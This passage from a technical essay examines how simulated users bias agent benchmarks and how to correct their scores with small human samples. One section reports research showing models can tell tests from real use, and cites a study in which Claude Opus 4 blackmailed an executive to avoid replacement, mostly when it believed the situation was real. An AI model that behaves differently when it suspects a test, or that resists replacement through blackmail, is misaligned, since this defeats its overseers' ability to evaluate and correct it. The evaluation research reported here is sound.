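MIMESIS conversations are also still easy to tell from human ones. A model asked to distinguish them was right about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for conversations simulated by Claude Opus 5 and 50% for guessing. MIMESIS can also exaggerate a trait. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing to give them and eventually asked for a transfer.

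Training agents with MIMESIS produced better agents than training them with GPT-5.5 as the user. Their average score with nine other simulated users rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and their score improved with all nine. This suggests that the agents had learned something more general than how to score well with one simulated user, although none of the nine was a person.

### A medical trial

The largest gap between people and simulated users is in medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what sort of care to seek. Some could consult a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

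When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models behind the chatbots, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. When simulated patients replaced the participants, they named one in 60.7% of cases.

The simulated patients revealed part of the problem, since they did much worse than the models alone. But a developer who tested only with them would have expected nearly twice the success that people had. The human participants often left out important details or missed the chatbot's correct suggestions. A language model playing a patient is good at avoiding both mistakes, because it can describe the symptoms in order and read every word of the reply.

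### Users who review files

These studies mostly concern people who ask for something and answer questions, and barely test people who open a spreadsheet and decide whether it is good enough. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding or research, and Seshadri and colleagues studied only an online shop. Chen and colleagues do not report comparing UniClawBench's simulated user with people.

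The nearest evidence comes from 459 conversations in which people wrote documents with an assistant and then rated it. Naous and colleagues had simulated users rate the same conversations and compared the rankings. When the Gemma models were only prompted, their ratings correlated very weakly with people's (0.07 to 0.23), compared with 0.38 to 0.42 for conversations about maths. Training raised the correlations for documents to between 0.27 and 0.34. These are small models, and GPT-5.4 may do better. Still, the simulated users were worst at judging document writing, the kind of work most like UniClawBench's.

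Some of the findings probably carry over to feedback from people. A simulated client is likely to be more polite than a real one and to write longer, tidier messages. The difference in politeness may not change UniClawBench results much, because a rude message can identify a problem as well as a polite one. The difference in length could matter more, because a real client might write only "sources are wrong" and leave the executor to work out which sources and why, while the simulated client usually explains.

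Early disclosure has no direct equivalent in UniClawBench, since the request already contains everything the simulated client knows. This removes a problem found in τ-bench, but it also means the simulated client can't have unstated preferences, so the benchmark never tests whether an executor can discover them. Real clients often know things they forgot to mention. For example, a client might reject an organisation chart because the CEO hates blue. Phan and colleagues found that unstated standards were the most common awkward habit in their data.

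The largest difference may be whether the client complains at all. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. Some of those people were right, because τ-bench's expected answers contain errors and a task can have more than one good solution. Others couldn't see that the agent had changed the wrong thing in the database.

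Clients who receive files may be in a similar position. They can see that a chart is missing but may not check whether each quotation in a spreadsheet matches its source. The earlier example of an agent with a 25% chance of success per attempt assumed that clients wrongly accept half of all failed attempts. If they accept 70.6% instead, the share of tasks that end with correct work after two follow-ups falls from 37.9% to 31.7%. UniClawBench's procedure, with a perfect supervisor, would give 57.8%.

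This suggests that UniClawBench's pass rates are higher than the same executors would achieve with ordinary clients. That isn't certain, because a real client can explain what the work is for, send an example of a good report, or notice from a chart that the company's structure is wrong. Someone who knows the subject may give better feedback in one sentence than GPT-5.4 does in a paragraph. The difference could also vary by task, if experts improved some results and novices lowered others.

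### Agents that recognise a test

An unrealistic user could also affect the test by revealing to the model that it is being tested. Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

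There is some evidence that agents act differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic didn't control what the model believed, so something else about those runs might explain part of the difference.

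An agent has less reason to act differently during a test when the task is preparing a spreadsheet than when the scenario involves blackmail, but it might check its work more carefully if it suspects that someone is grading it. UniClawBench's simulated client avoids words like "score" and "supervisor", but the agent could still find clues in the word "clawbench" in a file path, or in a client who is always patient, always specific and never wrong about whether the work is finished. Nobody has measured whether executors notice either clue, or whether their pass rates change when they do.

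### The case for simulated users

Zhou and colleagues document more faults in simulated users than anyone else discussed here, but they still consider them valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. A developer who has changed an agent's instructions wants to know within hours whether it now fails at tasks it used to complete. Recruiting hundreds of people to test each change would be impractical, and the simulated user's quirks matter less when both versions of the agent face the same ones.

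The argument works best when the bias is the same for every agent. If simulated users add ten points to every agent's success rate, the scores are too high but the ranking is right. But the bias may differ between agents. In tests by Chong and colleagues, changing the user from an expert to a novice reversed the order of Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o-mini.

The two studies that put people into τ-bench show how far a simulated customer's results are from a person's. They don't show whether people and simulated customers would pick the same agent as the best, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues tried a second agent with five of their simulated users and found that the order of the simulated users hardly changed, but they had no people talk to that agent.

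A large lead is more likely than a small one to remain when real people replace simulated users. Simulated users raised GPT-5.2's success rate by up to 14 points, so the bias would have to differ greatly between models to reverse the 32-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4.1 in UniClawBench. The two-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could easily disappear with real users.

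## How to check a simulated loop against people

Nobody has published results for UniClawBench with people in place of the simulated user, but the experiment would be fairly simple to set up. A tester would run the same executor on the same tasks under five conditions that differ only in what happens after an unsuccessful round.

### Five conditions on the same tasks

Each task begins with an ordinary first round. If the supervisor returns *continue*, the runner makes copies of the container and continues each one differently. The table gives invented results for 60 tasks.

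| What follows an unsuccessful round | Passes out of 60 | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | |
| A fixed "please continue" | 19 | Retrying |
| The simulated user, without the status signal | 22 | Reviewing the work |
| The simulated user, with the status signal | 28 | The supervisor's hint |
| A person who sees only what a user would see | 21 | Realism |

In this example, the executor gains four passes from trying again, three from a review of its work and six from the hint. A gain of six from the hint would be suspicious because the status signal can't identify a fault. It might mean the simulated user is receiving more of the supervisor's output than it should.

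The benchmark's normal loop produces seven more passes than the person does, so it overstates what this executor would achieve with such a client. Without the signal, the simulated user gets 22 passes and the person gets 21. Most of the overstatement would then come from the signal, and making the simulated user sound more human wouldn't remove that part.

The person should see the executor's messages and saved files but not its tool calls. Zhou and colleagues' study is a good model for the last condition because they kept the agent, the tasks and the grading fixed when they put people into τ-bench. But the participant's screen in their printed example appears to include the agent's tool calls, which τ-bench hides from its simulated customer. UniClawBench's simulated user does see tool calls, so a tester could add a version in which it sees only the messages and files. This would separate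 the effect of who the reviewer is from the effect of what the reviewer can see.

Before writing a message, the person should say whether they would have accepted the work. The runner requests a follow-up only when the supervisor has found a fault, so the tester should include some work that passed. Otherwise, the person could infer from the request that the work was faulty. These answers show how often clients would have stopped too early, which can't be determined from the pass counts alone.

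Sixty tasks are too few to distinguish three or four extra passes from luck. But the first four conditions need no people, so the tester could run them on all 400 tasks. If two conditions gave different results on a fifth of those tasks, the standard error of the difference in their pass rates would be about 2.2 percentage points.

The supervisor grades every condition and reads the follow-up messages in the transcript, so a tidy message from another copy of GPT-5.4 might influence its grade. To check for this, experts could regrade a sample from the saved files alone.

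A check on recorded runs takes less work. For *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine annotators read logged conversations and took the part of the user, to test whether the simulated user had stopped where a person would. A replay like this can show whether a person would have complained about a spreadsheet, but not what the executor would have done in response.

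### Changing a hidden criterion

The five conditions measure how much the hint raises the score, but they don't show whether the hidden criteria reach the executor. A tester can check this by changing a hidden criterion, keeping everything public the same, and seeing whether the follow-up message changes.

For example, a tester freezes the Library of Congress run at the end of round one and writes two versions of the rubric. One requires the five records to span at least three decades, and the other requires at least one map. The public task mentions neither requirement. Suppose the selected records meet neither requirement and the two requirements carry the same weight, so the two scores should be about the same. The supervisor grades the frozen work with each rubric, and the simulated user writes 50 follow-ups for each. Someone who has seen only the public task, the visible work and the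 two possible criteria then guesses which rubric was used for each message.

If nothing leaks, the guesses will be right about half the time. If a share $q$ of them is right, with $q$ above one half, the messages carry at least this much information about which rubric was in use:

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose a judge labels messages as human or simulated, with equal numbers of each, and is equally accurate on both. At 70% accuracy, each label provides 0.12 bits of information about the message's source, and at 90% it provides 0.53 bits. With 100 messages, pure guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score of 58% would be only weak evidence that the judge can tell the two apart.

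The tester should run this twice, first with the supervisor's actual signals and then with the four fields forced to be identical. If the messages still differ in the second run, the information is getting through by another route, such as the conversation history file. If they differ only in the first, the score or a label is causing the difference, which may be only a firmer tone.

A clean result for one criterion doesn't rule out leaks of others, so the test needs several criteria and several tasks.

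### Testing the realism score

Many researchers rely on an automatic realism score instead of recruiting people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested whether such scores fall, as they should, when the simulated user gets worse. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and design files. They replayed each session with a simulated user, then replayed it after adding one of ten faults to the simulated user, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping early, approving broken work or favouring one agent.

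Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults, even though a reliable fall in any one measure counted as detection. None of the three detected the favouritism, a serious fault in a test meant to compare agents.

One of these sets, from *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), measures realism by whether each message is consistent with the profile, goal and background knowledge in the simulated user's prompt. This is closer to functional fidelity than to realism, because nobody compares the messages with a person's. When every simulated user in a group had instructions to approve broken work, that group almost always scored higher than the normal one, even on the best of the VISTA measures. A user who accepts everything probably has fewer chances to contradict its profile.

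The same study's new measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed both the faults and the measures. None of the population-level measures distinguished a normal group from one in which half of the simulated users approved broken work. Stopping early made a group look more realistic on some measures, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people do.

### The right order and the right rate

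A simulated user that inflates every agent's success rate equally still ranks the agents correctly. A simulator can also get the average success rate right but the order backwards. For example, if three agents succeed on 30%, 40% and 50% of tasks with people, a simulator might give them rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. A developer choosing between agents mainly needs the correct order, while a company deciding whether an agent is good enough to use needs an accurate success rate.

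*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on ranking. It collected 909 conversations in which crowd workers used one of nine models for help with a maths problem or with writing a document. The workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in simulated versions of these conversations, and another instance of GPT-4o rated the assistant.

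The researchers compared a simple prompt, which asked the model to think before each message, with prompts that included a profile of the original user. For tutoring, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, it also included the person's writing style, background information and preferences. The table shows the Spearman correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations:

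| | Simple prompt | With a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Documents, 27 groups | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Tutoring, nine models | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Documents, nine models | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The 27 groups combine each model with a difficulty level or type of document. Dou and colleagues emphasise the figures for these groups, which profiles clearly improved. But someone choosing an assistant wants to know how the nine models rank. For tutoring, the simple prompt already produced almost the right ranking. For documents, both prompts did poorly, partly because people rated most of the models similarly, giving seven of the nine average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. Profiles helped more when the ratings were of the finished document instead of the conversation, raising the correlation across the nine models from 0.57 to 0.90.

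Some of the benefit may not carry over to new users. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation it then simulated, so the profile could partly reflect how well the assistant did. For example, a student who keeps asking for clarification may have had a confusing tutor. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* includes this problem in its list of ten faults, describing a simulated user who stays critical of a new agent because the original user was unhappy with the old one.

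A good correlation also doesn't show that simulated users succeed at the same rate as people. In SimulatorArena, 65% of the people tutored by GPT-4 Turbo reached the right answer, compared with 84% of the simulated students. The two groups worked on different problems, about 50 each, so the simulation may not account for the whole gap.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared an agent's success rate with simulated customers to its rate with people. In 483 human conversations on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When GPT-5.4 mini played the customer with no added persona, the success rate was off by 9 points. PPol, a method for generating more human-like personas, did best on the paper's two measures of naturalness, but the agent's success rate with it was off by 22 points.

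RealUserSim, which builds personas from real conversations, came within 5 points of the human success rate when it used personas sampled from its own collection. This was the closest of all the methods with that model, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have picked it. But the reasons for failure didn't match, because the share of failures that were the customer's fault differed from the human share by 38 points, compared with 8 points without a persona.

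Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, improved the success rate with one of three models, made little difference with another and made it worse with the third. All these results involve a single agent, so they don't show whether any of the methods would rank agents correctly.

Testers can check a ranking without people if they already know the right order. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a paper on simulated users of search engines, describes tests on sets of systems with an expected pattern of performance. For UniClawBench, a tester could compare an executor with a copy that has only five minutes per turn. If the copy didn't score lower, something would be wrong with the loop. Passing would be weaker evidence that the loop works, because agents that are nearly equal are harder to rank.

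### Correcting the rate with a small human sample

To estimate an agent's success rate with people, testers need to run only some of the tasks with people. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of real outcomes with a large set of model predictions. The method uses the small set to measure how far off the predictions are, then corrects the large set by that amount. It requires no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions.

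Here the prediction for a task is whether the executor passes with the simulated user. Let $s_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for a person. With $N$ tasks run only with the simulated user and $n$ further tasks run with both, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+n}(s_j-h_j)$$

Suppose the executor passes 45% of 400 tasks with the simulated user. On the 60 additional tasks in the earlier table, it passes 28 with the simulated user and 21 with people. The simulated user therefore inflates the pass rate by 7 tasks in 60, or 11.7 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 45% − 11.7% = 33.3%.

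The uncertainty depends on how often the two results disagree. Suppose they disagree on 13 of the 60 tasks, with ten passed only with the simulated user and three only with the person. If $p$ is the pass rate on the 400 tasks, $D$ is the share of the 60 that disagree and $d$ is the correction, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{D-d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{400}+\frac{0.217-0.117^2}{60}} \approx 0.063$$

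*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for pass-or-fail labels. The standard error is about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 21% to 46%. Without the correction, the 400 tasks would give an interval of 40% to 50%, which is much narrower but does not account for the bias.

The 60 human runs alone give 35%, with a standard error of 6.2 points. The other 400 runs add nothing to this estimate, because the simulated user disagrees with people too often for its results to carry full weight.

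Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda(\bar s_N-\bar s_n)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the human pass rate, and $\bar s_N$ and $\bar s_n$ are the simulated user's pass rates on the 400 and the 60 tasks. A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human pass rate. The best weight can be calculated from the data and is about 0.48 in this example. The estimate becomes 34.2%, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Getting the same standard error from people alone would take about 84 tasks, so adding the 400 simulated runs is equivalent to adding about 24 human ones.

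More simulated runs wouldn't help much. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and colleagues that limits the gain in effective sample size to a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and real outcomes. In the example $\rho$ is 0.57, so even with unlimited simulated runs, 60 people could provide only about as much information as 89 people without simulation.

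Part of the disagreement between simulated users and people arises because people differ from each other. SimulatorArena had 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem, and in 35% of the pairs one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. Disagreement on 13 of 60 tasks therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is behaving oddly. Running the simulated user several times on each task and using the average result as the prediction would probably raise the correlation, and it costs far less than recruiting more people.

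Recent work mostly uses the method to correct scores from model graders. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, combines a small set of human labels with many model labels to evaluate ranked results, and tests the approach on a public benchmark and a commercial experiment. No published agent benchmark seems to have used the method to correct for a simulated user. The mathematics is the same, but the correlation with human results may well be lower, because a simulated user and a person have different conversations instead of judging the same answer.

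The closest work with simulated users is *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026). It uses simulated customers to predict the results of commercial experiments, checks the predictions against known past results, and measures the bias for each customer group.

### When the correction fails

The corrected rate applies to people like those in the sample. If the 60 runs used crowd workers and the real clients will be accountants, 33.3% could be too high or too low, and the standard error would not reflect this. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate on the same tasks differed between groups of Americans. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* warns that simulations may be least accurate for infrequent customers and underrepresented groups. Measuring the correction separately for each group would help, but it requires enough people in each group.

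The tasks must be representative too, so the tester should choose the 60 tasks at random from the full set. Short tasks are easier to find participants for, since few people will want to check a long audit of software licences. But if people are given only short tasks, and mostly agree with the simulated user on them, the correction will be too small for the longer ones. The tester should also run both versions at about the same time, because live websites change.

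A correction measured on one executor may not apply to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* makes this point about model graders, whose errors can change with each release of an agent because the work they grade changes. The same could happen with simulated users. If a new executor writes more convincing reports, it might persuade more people to accept faulty work while the simulated user keeps complaining, and subtracting the old 11.7 points from the new score would then be wrong. Changing the simulated user's model also calls for a new human sample, since Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points between two Claude models in that role.

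The correction also does not remove the supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor decides what counts as a pass in both sets of runs. In UniClawBench, the supervisor disagreed with the experts on 4 of 50 trajectories. If it passes the same faulty spreadsheet whether a person or a model wrote the follow-up, the two errors cancel out in the comparison and the corrected rate is still too high. Having experts grade the 60 human runs and using their verdicts for $h_i$ would correct for the supervisor's errors as well as the simulated user's.
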